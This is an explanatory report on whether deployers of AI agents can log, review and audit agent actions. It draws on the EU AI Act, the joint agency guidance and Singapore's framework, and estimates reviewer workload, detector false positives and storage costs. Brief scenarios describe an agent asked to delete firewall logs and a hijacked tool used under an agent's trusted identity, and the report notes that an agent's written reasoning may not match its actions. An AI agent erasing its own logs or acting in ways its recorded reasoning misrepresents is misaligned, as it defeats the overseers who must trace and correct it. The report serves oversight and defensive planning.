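# Whether organizations that deploy AI agents can log, review and audit what the agents do

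## What agent oversight asks deployers to do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software, such as sending messages, changing records or running code. Use of agents at work grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and lawmakers, cybersecurity agencies and researchers have published rules and advice on supervising them. Nearly all of this guidance relies on records of what agents do. An organization using an agent is usually expected to log the agent's actions, have someone review the log, and have the whole arrangement independently checked from time to time. Organizations have kept logs of other software for decades, so there is evidence on how well they do it.

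### A wrong address in a customer database

A wholesaler might let an agent read its shared inbox and edit its customer database to handle routine requests. If a customer writes that its warehouse has moved, the agent could enter the new address for another customer with almost the same name. Three weeks later, a pallet of goods might arrive at a building where nobody ordered it, and an employee would have to work out what happened.

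She starts with the database. Like most business software, it keeps a log, a time-stamped record of each event. The entry for the change shows the field, the old and new values, the time, and the account that made the edit. If the agent shares that account with two other automated scripts, or works under the account of the clerk who set it up, she can't tell from the entry who or what made the change. The email system keeps a separate log, which records the arrival of the customer's message. The agent's own steps are recorded in a third place, often on the servers of the provider, the company that develops or supplies the model, agent or platform. That record shows the message the agent read, the search it ran, the two similar names it got back, and the one it picked. The wholesaler is the deployer, the organization that uses the agent in its own work. To find the cause, its employee must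 join the three sets of entries into an audit trail: linked logs complete enough to reconstruct who or what did something, when, and on whose authority.

Many larger organizations have a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches their systems for signs of attack or misuse. The team uses security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers logs in one place, searches them and raises alerts, automatic notices that a logged event may need attention. An alert about a harmless event is called a false positive. Analysts who handle too many alerts, most of them unimportant, become less attentive and careful, which is known as alert fatigue. In the wholesaler's case there would probably have been no alert, since an authorized agent made a permitted change during working hours. To catch the error earlier, a person or program had to compare the email with the record.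 This kind of check is called review, which means examining agent actions or logs before or soon after the action. An audit is a periodic check, by someone who does not run the system, that records and controls are sound. An auditor might never look at this edit, but would object to the shared account.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies co-wrote, includes a harder version of the same case. Several agents share the work of approving payments or updating records, and one outcome is wrong. Because each agent handled only part of the task and the logs are fragmented, nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a tool that a purchasing agent relies on, then uses the agent's trusted identity to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs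 look legitimate, which delays detection.

### From research proposals to rules

Proposals to log and monitor agents routinely are only a few years old. Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, proposed a first set of practices in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They wanted users to be able to see what an agent had done and why, and each agent to be traceable to an accountable person. Because they expected people to lack the time to read everything, they suggested that a second AI system monitor the first. Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assessed three ways to get it: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. These measures are easiest to apply where one company runs agents for many users. For agents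 that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues proposed relying on suppliers of computing power and software services, but warned that this could reduce privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds the records.

By mid-2026, four prominent texts contained versions of these proposals. The EU AI Act is a law. The joint guidance is advice from agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom; CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) is voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued it in January and published the current version in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes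 itself as "not a policy document", but a companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including traceable identity, auditability and human oversight.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The Act's logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs third-party assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers sensitive fields such as recruitment and staff management, education, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. Article 6(3) exempts systems in those fields that pose no significant risk because, for instance, they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a later assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The provider decides whether its system is exempt and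 must document that decision.

The wholesaler's agent is therefore outside the high-risk class, as are most agents that answer order queries, book meetings, reconcile invoices or write code for internal tools. The agent would be high-risk if the firm used it to rank job applicants.

As of December 2026, deployers do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties either. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators cited delays to technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows no change to the wording of the four central articles (12, 14, 19 and 26). For AI in regulated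 products, the Commission may limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 where sector law already gives equal protection, but not Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties.

Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems that reached the market before the new dates are also exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The article does not mention replacing the underlying model, a common update for agents, so it is unclear how long an agent would keep the exemption.

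### Who must record, and what

Article 12 assigns the first step to the provider, who must build a high-risk system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For every other use, the provider decides which events are relevant, whereas the logging mandate for US federal agencies lists each type of log required.

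Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would be ample in the wholesaler's case, where the error surfaced after three weeks. But its employee also needs the record of the agent's own steps, which is on the provider's servers. Authorities can obtain such logs on a reasoned request under Article 21, but neither Article 19 nor Article 26 gives deployers that right. Where relevant, the provider's instructions for use must explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. Beyond that, the deployer depends on its contract. IMDA advises organizations to ask outside suppliers for logs of tool calls and access history and, if a supplier lacks them, to look for an alternative or give the agent less to do.

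The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is much more demanding about what logs should contain, and it sorts its recommendations by audience. Developers and vendors, called providers in this report, should build in comprehensive logging by default, keep unified audit logs of exchanges between agents, and record tool use in a form that people can read. Operators, who include deployers, should maintain comprehensive logs and monitor user prompts, tool calls, interactions with memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. The agencies acknowledge that this produces very large logs, much of whose content is repetitive, loosely structured or unnecessary for oversight. They recommend storage-efficient methods that lose no critical information, but leave the operator to decide which information is critical.

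IMDA instead tells organizations to decide first what they want the logs for, such as stepping in while the agent works or finding faults afterwards, and to prioritize high-risk activities. One of its two examples of such an activity is updating database records, so the wholesaler's edit would qualify. This is easier than logging everything, but it leaves gaps in the logs wherever the deployer misjudged the risk.

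The value of an agent's recorded reasoning as evidence is less certain. In a trial that Google ran with Singaporean agencies, testers gave an agent personal details that did not belong in an application for social assistance, and the agent included them in a significant number of cases. The testers learned from the logged reasoning that the agent sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had, which pointed them to a specific fix. But IMDA, which reports the trial, warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Keeping the reasoning can help a deployer find the cause of an error, but the deployer should still check it against the actions in the log.

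Logs also need protection from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs," and the agent has permission to do both. They recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that any request to delete logs require a person's approval. IMDA wants records of failures and problematic behavior to be impossible to delete.

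A deployer can do all of this only if it knows which agents it has. The joint guidance calls for a trusted registry of agents, checked periodically against the agents actually running. IMDA wants a central system to issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, with a person, department or supervising agent answerable for each, to prevent "agent sprawl". The term resembles "SaaS sprawl", the spread of online software services (software as a service) through an organization beyond what its IT staff can track. The Act has registration duties for high-risk systems, which public bodies must comply with when they deploy such systems, but Article 26 does not require a private firm to keep a list of its agents.

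### Who must look, and how soon

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign them and to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider's instructions largely determine how closely the deployer monitors it.

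Neither article sets a deadline for a person to review a given action or log. The Act's urgent deadlines start when the deployer learns of a problem or has reason to suspect one. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay" and suspend use. A deployer that has identified a serious incident must report it immediately. If a problem goes unnoticed for three weeks, the deployer has missed no deadline in Article 26, provided that it followed the instructions on monitoring. The Act sets no limit on the time between an agent's error and its detection, an interval that security specialists measure for break-ins and call dwell time.

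The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for much faster oversight. Operators should monitor agents in real time, use automated rules to raise alerts or pause the agent, and run several independent monitoring systems whose results they can compare. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. A change of address is small and reversible, so it would probably go through without approval, and the wholesaler would have to rely on monitoring after the fact. The agencies acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring and that errors may then go unnoticed, but they still recommend it. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for continuous monitoring and comprehensive logging. In August, after an incident in which an agent misbehaved, an agency notice (Australian Signals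 Directorate, 2026) advised having a person review, approve and monitor agent actions.

IMDA is the most explicit about rationing human oversight. It states that continuous oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale" and asks organizations to sort alerts by priority. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority one may halt the agent until a person has assessed it. This is the closest any of the texts comes to a timetable, though the deployer still chooses the schedule and the thresholds. In one of the framework's case studies, Tencent's coding agent needs no approval to read files. Approval to edit them lasts for a whole session, and approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project, so one click may cover many later actions. In another, Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock. Its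 employees vet every outside message before it reaches the firm's first public-facing agent, and the company expects to drop this control as the agent improves.

The Singapore Consensus does not assign reviewers or review times. Bengio and colleagues stress that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that no single actor can make agents reliable. They also report that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight system. Deployers who automate review face the same problem, usually with fewer specialists.

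Article 26 of the Act does not require deployers to commission audits. The joint guidance recommends continuous auditing that combines human review with automated log analysis. It also recommends regular audits of identities and privileges, which might have exposed the wholesaler's shared account. IMDA suggests auditing the human reviewers as well, by tracking how often they reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A low rate may also mean that the agent is good, and a deployer can tell which is true only by re-examining a sample of the approved actions, which adds to the review work.

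### Staff and money

Oversight requires staff, but the texts give little guidance on how many. Article 26 requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources. The Act's oversight articles set a number only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The 2026 amendment softened the general duty on AI literacy, which covers deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The recitals give the burden on smaller enterprises as one reason for the change. They also call on the Commission to give its AI Office adequate money and enough permanent staff with technical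 expertise, but make no comparable request for the people who will oversee AI systems inside companies. However, the Commission's planned guidelines must now cover Article 26 and pay particular attention to small firms.

The joint guidance tells organizations to assign responsibility for errors and build AI literacy. It doesn't estimate how many people real-time monitoring would take or what the storage would cost. IMDA's framework is more specific about roles, with product teams monitoring agents after release and cybersecurity teams setting baseline protections and responding to incidents. It says overseers should be trained in how agents commonly fail and should know the subject well enough to judge an agent's work. It also gives no figures for staff or budgets.

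In one of its case studies, GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, gave its own developers two coding agents in October 2025, for use only on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It began to set up central logging and monitoring during that first phase, to prepare for a wider release. GovTech had limited the risk beforehand, but even this specialist agency, with engineers to spare for the task, deployed agents before it had central logs.

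### Five capacities

The assumption that deployers can oversee agents through records breaks down into five abilities, each of which an organization may have or lack.

| Capacity | What the wholesaler would need | Where the texts call for it |
|---|---|---|
| List the agents | To know that an agent edits the customer database, under which account and on whose behalf | Registry checked against running agents (Australian Signals Directorate); central catalogue of identities (IMDA) |
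| Record their actions | Entries for the message read, the search run and the record changed | Article 12 of the AI Act, for high-risk systems; comprehensive logs in the joint guidance; priority to risky actions in the Singapore framework |
| Keep and retrieve the records | To find the entries three weeks later and join them across three systems | Six months under Articles 19 and 26; protection against deletion in the joint guidance and the Singapore framework |
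| Review them in time | To notice the mismatch before the goods leave | Articles 14 and 26, without a review interval; real-time monitoring in the joint guidance; review by priority in the Singapore framework |
| Audit and act on the findings | An outsider to question the shared account, and someone with the authority to change it | Regular audits in the joint guidance and the Singapore framework; no such duty on deployers in Article 26 |

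Each capacity depends on those before it. If nobody has listed an agent, nobody is likely to collect its logs, and an auditor who samples only the collected logs will not discover the agent. Telemetry, the data that software and networks automatically record about their use, can sometimes reveal an unlisted agent if someone compares the data with the list.

The capacities also grow at different rates. The list gets longer with each new agent, while storage grows with each action. The work of review depends on the number of actions, the share examined and the time each examination takes. If a firm's agents take twice as many actions and it has the same reviewers, it has to halve the share it examines, halve the time it spends on each, or reduce both by less.

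## Calculations of how much review agents would need

A company with 200 agents that each take 500 actions a day would have 100,000 actions a day to review. These figures, and the reading times and error rates that follow, are illustrative, and readers can replace them with a real company's numbers.

### Reading every action

If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each action, a day's actions take about 833 hours to read. That would require 104 people working eight hours without breaks, or about one reviewer for every two agents. Thirty seconds might be enough to see that an agent changed a customer's address, but not to compare the new address with the customer's email, which would have caught the wholesaler's mistake. At two minutes per action, the company would need 417 reviewers.

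*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs needing review in a given period, L is the time one review takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L stays above C, oversight becomes nominal. Training, tools and hiring can raise C, but not as fast as AI output can grow. An organization may also be slow to notice the problem, because its statistics include only the errors that reviewers catch. If p is the share of outputs with an error and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, they catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d), and both numbers grow with volume.

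### Adding a detector

Software can reduce V by examining every action first and passing only the suspicious ones to reviewers. Assume that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, which makes ten a day, and that the software catches 95% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then raises about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 or 10 are real. An alert takes longer to review than a routine action because the reviewer has to find out what happened. At ten minutes each, the alerts take 168 hours a day, which requires 21 reviewers.

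The detector cuts the staff by four-fifths, but the remaining work is monotonous. Each reviewer handles 48 alerts a day and sees a real one about every other day. Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real:

P(harmful | alert) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags. With the example's numbers, the share of alerts that are for harmful actions is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or 0.94%, about 1 in 106. Most people would guess a much higher share for a detector that flags only 1% of harmless actions, because they overlook how rare harmful actions are. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy.

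The false positive rate matters most:

| False positive rate | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,009 | 0.19% | 104 |
| 1% | 1,009 | 0.94% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 109 | 8.7% | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 19 or 20 | 49% | 0.4 |
| 0.001% | 10 or 11 | 90% | 0.2 |

At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector saves no labor, because it flags about one action in twenty and reviewing an alert takes twenty times as long as a routine reading. Better detection would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. If the detector caught every harmful action but still flagged 1% of the others, that share would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false positives helps much more, but a stricter detector usually misses more harmful actions. If the company cut the false positive rate to 0.1% by accepting a detection rate of 60%, two or three reviewers could handle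 the alerts, but the detector would miss four harmful actions a day instead of one every two days.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this calculation for intrusions into a small computer network. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, the same number as the agent actions in the example. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the network's one security officer would get 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson thought the officer would soon ignore all the alarms, even with enough time to check each one. He based this on research in power stations, mills and ships,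 because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. Agents may be different, since they cause some of the harm themselves. If harmful actions grow at the same rate as all actions, the share of alerts that are real stays the same, but the company still needs twice as many reviewers each time activity doubles.

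The example also assumes that a reviewer judges the last alert of the day as well as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers 5 actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because routine referrals use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. If so, the share of harm that people catch depends partly on the detector's settings, and a calculation with a fixed detection rate overestimates how much harm busy teams catch.

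### Reading a random sample

Some organizations may prefer to read a random sample. If reviewers read a share s of all actions, they miss any particular harmful action with probability 1 − s, so the chance that they see at least one of k harmful actions is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With a 1% sample and ten harmful actions, that chance is 9.6%. The sample contains 1,000 actions, about a day's work for one reviewer at 30 seconds each.

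A 95% chance of sampling at least one of the ten harmful actions would require reading 26% of all actions, which takes 27 reviewers, more than the detector requires. The sample would include only two or three of the ten on average, while the detector flags nine or ten. Sampling is better suited to faults that recur. If the agents take ten harmful actions every day, a 1% daily sample has about an even chance of including one within a week and a 95% chance within a month. For a single wrong address, the chance stays at 1%. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognizes the error on sight.

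In the example, the company would need years of sampling to learn whether its detector really catches 95% of harmful actions. The detector misses only one every two days, and a 1% sample would include one of these misses about every 200 days. Planting known errors is faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting synthetic failures and known bad outputs into the stream of approvals and measuring how many the human overseers catch. The same method would work for a detector, but it only tests for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

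### Queues and night shifts

The detector raises 1,009 alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, 21 reviewers can handle 1,008 of them. If one reviewer leaves, the remaining 20 can handle 960, and 49 alerts are left over each day. After a month the backlog is about 1,500, and a new alert waits a day and a half. After a year the backlog is about 18,000, and the wait is almost 19 days. Alerts keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue gets, so it will keep growing unless the company adds reviewers, spends less time on each alert, closes some alerts unread or has the agents do less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance and requiring the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers when the load exceeds it.

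Capacity equal to the average load is also too little, because alerts arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save idle minutes from a quiet hour for a busy one. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and random handling times, the average number of alerts waiting or under review is ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the load as a share of capacity. That average is 4 when the load is 80% of capacity, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A team that shares one queue does better, but its queue also grows without limit as the load approaches 100%.

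Agents can work at night and on weekends, and their reviewers need days off. Keeping one seat staffed around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes 4.2 employees working 40-hour weeks, or nearly five after allowing for vacations, sickness and training. Expel's *How do I know if my SOC is overwhelmed?*, a guide from a company that sells security monitoring, gives eight to ten analysts as the minimum for continuous coverage, which is enough for two seats. In the example, 168 hours of alerts a day would fill seven seats, so the company would have to employ 29 to 35 people to have the equivalent of 21 at work every day.

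This minimum is hardest on small deployers. If high-priority alerts halt the agent, as Singapore's framework allows, a wholesaler that gets one such alert a week must either pay someone to be available at night or leave the agent stopped until morning.

### A published estimate for security teams

The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) has a similar calculation for security operations centers. SANS trains cybersecurity professionals, and one of its instructors, Mathias Fuchs, wrote the paper. He calculated that a mid-sized organization with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts, working without breaks, to spend ten minutes on each alert. The arithmetic is right, since 4,500 alerts would take 750 hours, or 93.75 eight-hour shifts.

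TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which recommends that AI investigate alerts while analysts still make the decisions, and uses TandemTrace's platform as its example. A high estimate of the human workload supports that recommendation, so the inputs need checking. In the abstract, Fuchs gives a figure of "upwards of 3,000" alerts a day, which would take about 63 analysts. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) lends this higher figure some support, citing a global study that found 4,484 alerts a day per team.

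*Baseline for Security Operations*, from the Western Australian government's security operations center (WA SOC), allows about 15 minutes per incident, so ten minutes per alert is not obviously too long. Using 15 minutes would raise Fuchs's estimate to 141 analysts and the agent example's to 32. However, the guide counts only incidents that need investigation, and puts the number at two or three a day in an organization with 50 to 200 staff, which is less than an hour of work a day. Much of the difference between these estimates therefore comes from what they count, and from how many alerts software filters out or combines before a person sees them.

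Few security teams could review every alert in either calculation. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size for a fully staffed security operations center is 2 to 10 people. Ten people can staff two seats around the clock and review 288 alerts a day at ten minutes each. That is 6% of the alerts in Fuchs's calculation and 29% of those in the agent example.

### What the records cost to keep

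Storage is much cheaper than review, but its cost varies more. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured 272 bytes per event for a plain log and 512 bytes for one built to reveal tampering. At 512 bytes each, the example's 100,000 actions a day would take up 51 megabytes. To let outsiders verify the log, the company could post one digital fingerprint for every 100 events to a public blockchain, which the paper estimates would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The paper's events came mostly from a synthetic workload, and 512 bytes is too little to hold a long email or document that an agent read.

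Fuller records take more space per task, so total storage depends on the number of tasks. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 10.8 tool calls per user request in coding agents. If the example's agents are similar and each tool call is one action, 100,000 actions would come from about 9,300 tasks. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports an average of 13 kilobytes per run for a trace and a receipt that supports later checks. At that size, 9,300 runs a day would take about 120 megabytes.

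Agents in real use can produce far more data. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that prepares supply-chain quotes, whose operator reported 56 gigabytes of stored data after about 1,000 rounds of agent work. If one round corresponds to one task, the example's agents would produce about 520 gigabytes a day, ten thousand times as much as the 512-byte log. In the eight tasks that Yu and colleagues measured directly, the median was 715 kilobytes but the 90th percentile was 81 megabytes, so a company that budgeted for storage based on a typical task would badly underestimate what it needed.

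Storing six months of the 512-byte log would cost less than 20 cents a month, and storing six months of the largest records would cost about $1,900 a month, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Searchable storage usually costs more. The largest records would cost about $380,000 a year in a SIEM, assuming the supplier charges $2 per gigabyte taken in. Reviewers would cost far more than storage. The Western Australian guide puts outsourced basic analysts at about A$200 an hour, so 168 hours of alert review a day would cost about A$34,000.

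Much of the data in agents' records is repeated. When Yu and colleagues had agents check a 2-kilobyte status file 200 times, LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, saved the full history at every step and produced 323 megabytes of records. Storing repeated content only once shrank the records of seven toolkits by factors of 5 to 33, and the restored records passed every check. An eighth toolkit, SmolAgents, saved no records by default. Yu and colleagues worry more about the duties that come with stored data, such as governing it and deleting it on time, than about the price of disks.

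### Real workloads and whole tasks

Measured action counts are hard to compare with 500 per agent per day. The 43 developers in Zhu and colleagues' data made about 430,000 tool calls in roughly eight months, or about 40 per developer per day. These were researchers using coding agents at their desks, and an agent that answers requests all night could do far more. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found 35,037 sessions in one day's records from a deployed coding agent. At Zhu and colleagues' average of 101 calls per session, that would be 3.5 million calls, though probably for many separate users. The median session in *TraceLab* had 25 calls, but the busiest 1% had more than 1,400 each.

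The rate of harm is even less certain. Reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* only partly agreed on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Reviewers could instead concentrate on actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls were irreversible. In the example, that would be 800 actions a day, which one reviewer could read at 30 seconds each. However, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, judge each call separately, and could not see how the calls formed longer sequences. The wholesaler's change of address was reversible, but the delivery that followed was much harder to undo. Anthropic also found that 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, so the people who use the agents may already do part of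 the review work.

Harmful actions may also come in clusters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes cascades, in which one error influences several later steps. If the day's ten harmful actions are unrelated, the detector will almost always catch most of them. If they all follow from one mistake, and the detector catches either all ten or none, it will catch all ten on 19 days out of 20 and none on the other, although the average is the same. If reviewers sample 1% of whole tasks, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the ten actions when each is in a different task, but only a 1% chance when all ten are in the same task. If they do sample that task, they see the entire sequence.

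Reviewing whole tasks instead of single actions could cut the number of reviewers from 104 to 39, if a reviewer can judge each of the 9,300 tasks in two minutes. There is no saving if the reviewer still has to spend 30 seconds reading every action. A detector that judges whole tasks could also reduce the work. With the same 95% and 1% rates and ten harmful tasks a day, it would raise about 100 alerts a day, enough work for two reviewers. A detector that judges single actions has about a one in ten chance of wrongly flagging something in an 11-action task, so combining its alerts by task could still leave as many as 950 to review.

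An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of its work people must check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At the example's 9,300 tasks a day, the second system would need almost 900 more reviews a day than the first.

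## Surveys of security teams and of companies using agents

The company in the 200-agent example needed 21 reviewers at work every day to keep up with its detector's alerts. Few security teams are that large, and many companies have no security team. Surveys give rough figures for the size of security teams, the share of companies without one, and how much of their agents' activity managers believe they can see. However, respondents describe their own organizations, and nobody checked their answers against logs.

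### How many people watch the alerts

For the SANS Institute's 2025 survey of security operations centers (SOCs), Crowley collected answers from about 450 security staff and managers in 57 countries. Most respondents were in the United States. When asked how many people a SOC needs, they most often said ten full-time employees, and Crowley recommends planning around that number. Those ten also have to cover incident response, engineering and threat intelligence (research on attackers and their methods).

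If four of the ten do this other work, the remaining six can staff only one seat around the clock. They can review 14% of the alerts in the example, half as many as the full ten could. That figure holds only if the team has nothing else to watch, but companies hired these analysts to look for attackers, and checking whether an authorized agent entered the right address would be extra work.

Crowley found that 79% of security operations centers (SOCs) operate around the clock, although the most common team size is 2 to 10 people. A team of three or four can't keep even one person on duty at all hours, so it has to cover some hours with on-call staff or a contractor. Of the 443 respondents who described how their SOC sorts and escalates alerts, 183 use contractors for at least part of that work. A contractor's analyst can see that an agent changed a customer's address, but probably doesn't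 know whether the customer moved.

The 2025 survey also found that staff in 42% of SOCs put all incoming data into the SIEM, often with no plan for managing or retrieving it. Crowley calls this "easy to justify today and hard to pay for tomorrow." The fullest agent records would be especially expensive to load into a SIEM, and the wholesaler's employee would still have to find a few entries about one address among everything else. Elastic, which sponsored the survey, sells a SIEM, so this criticism of how customers use SIEMs does not obviously serve its interests.

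The follow-up, SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), draws on 444 practitioners, about 150 of whom also completed a second part on metrics, threat intelligence and satisfaction with technology. SANS surveyed 69 senior executives separately. Neither group reached a consensus on what holds SOCs back. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, practitioners named lack of skilled staff most often, but only 14% did so. In its announcement of the results, SANS Institute (2026) reports that 24% of the executives, or about 17 people, chose lack of enterprise-wide visibility as their biggest barrier, ahead of staffing.

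The two groups disagree more clearly about management. Of the executives, 59% said that management pays close attention to SOC hiring and retention, compared with 32% of practitioners. Even with so few executives, this 27-point gap is too wide to be due to sampling error, and SANS has found it every year that it asked. Part of the gap may exist because the executives and practitioners don't necessarily work for the same companies. If agents doubled a team's alerts, its request for more analysts would go to executives, most of whom think that management already pays close attention to staffing.

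The usual statistics would not help the team make its case. Infosecurity Magazine notes that security operations centers have reported the number of incidents handled more often than any other metric for ten years in a row. That number can rise every month even as a team misses a growing share of incidents.

SOCs may also be monitoring the wrong systems to detect what agents do. In the 2026 survey, 86% of respondents said that alerts from endpoint security tools, which monitor laptops and servers, prompt them to respond, compared with 78% for SIEM alerts. An agent that runs on its provider's servers and edits an online database may never use a machine that the deployer's endpoint tools monitor. SOCs have been slow to extend monitoring to other equipment. Only 45% even partially monitor industrial control systems and internet-connected devices, which companies have had for much longer than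 agents.

AI could make up for some of the missing staff. According to the SANS Institute, 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. When analysts each use AI differently, a manager can't easily tell how much review time it saves or whether its results are sound.

### Firms without a security team

SANS surveys people who work in security, so its respondents come from organizations with at least some security staff. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) gives a better view of ordinary firms. The two UK government departments commissioned the research firm Ipsos to survey a representative sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. In the previous 12 months, 32% of the businesses had used tools designed for security monitoring. About a third monitor what users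 do on their systems (33% in the detailed table, 30% in the summary).

Only 29% of businesses, and 70% of large businesses (those with at least 250 employees), have a list of their critical assets. The large businesses without such a list are unlikely to have a reliable list of their AI agents.

In firms with fewer than ten employees, the person most responsible for cybersecurity is usually the chief executive, the owner or another senior manager. Only 3% of these firms put forward someone in an IT role. One proprietor told interviewers he had asked his family for recommendations because "all the grandkids are sort of into it." Such a firm can easily subscribe to an agent that answers its email, but the only person available to review the agent's logs is the one running the business.

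Outside providers handle at least some security work for 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium-sized ones, but only 15% of all businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. The wholesaler in the earlier example would probably depend on the IT contractor that manages its database and the company that provides the agent, and might never have asked either of them what records it keeps.

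DSIT and the Home Office also asked businesses about AI. They found that 31% were using it, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of this group, or about 7% of all businesses, had practices to manage the cybersecurity risks. The share among actual users could be higher, because the group includes firms that were only considering AI and had no reason to have such practices yet.

The European Union's statistics office, Eurostat, has asked firms about logs. According to the Financial Mirror, 45% of EU enterprises kept log files for analysis after security incidents in 2019, while 87% kept their software up to date. INE, Spain's statistics office, found that 37.3% of Spanish firms keep such logs. It also found that 34% of firms with 10 to 49 employees had a monitoring system that could detect suspicious activity, compared with 57% of medium-sized firms and 82% of firms with 250 or more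 employees.

These figures probably understate how many firms have logs. Online business software often keeps logs by default, as the wholesaler's database did, and a manager who has never needed them may answer that the firm keeps none. But a firm that doesn't know it has logs won't review them, and it may let them expire before it learns they exist.

### Some actions or every action

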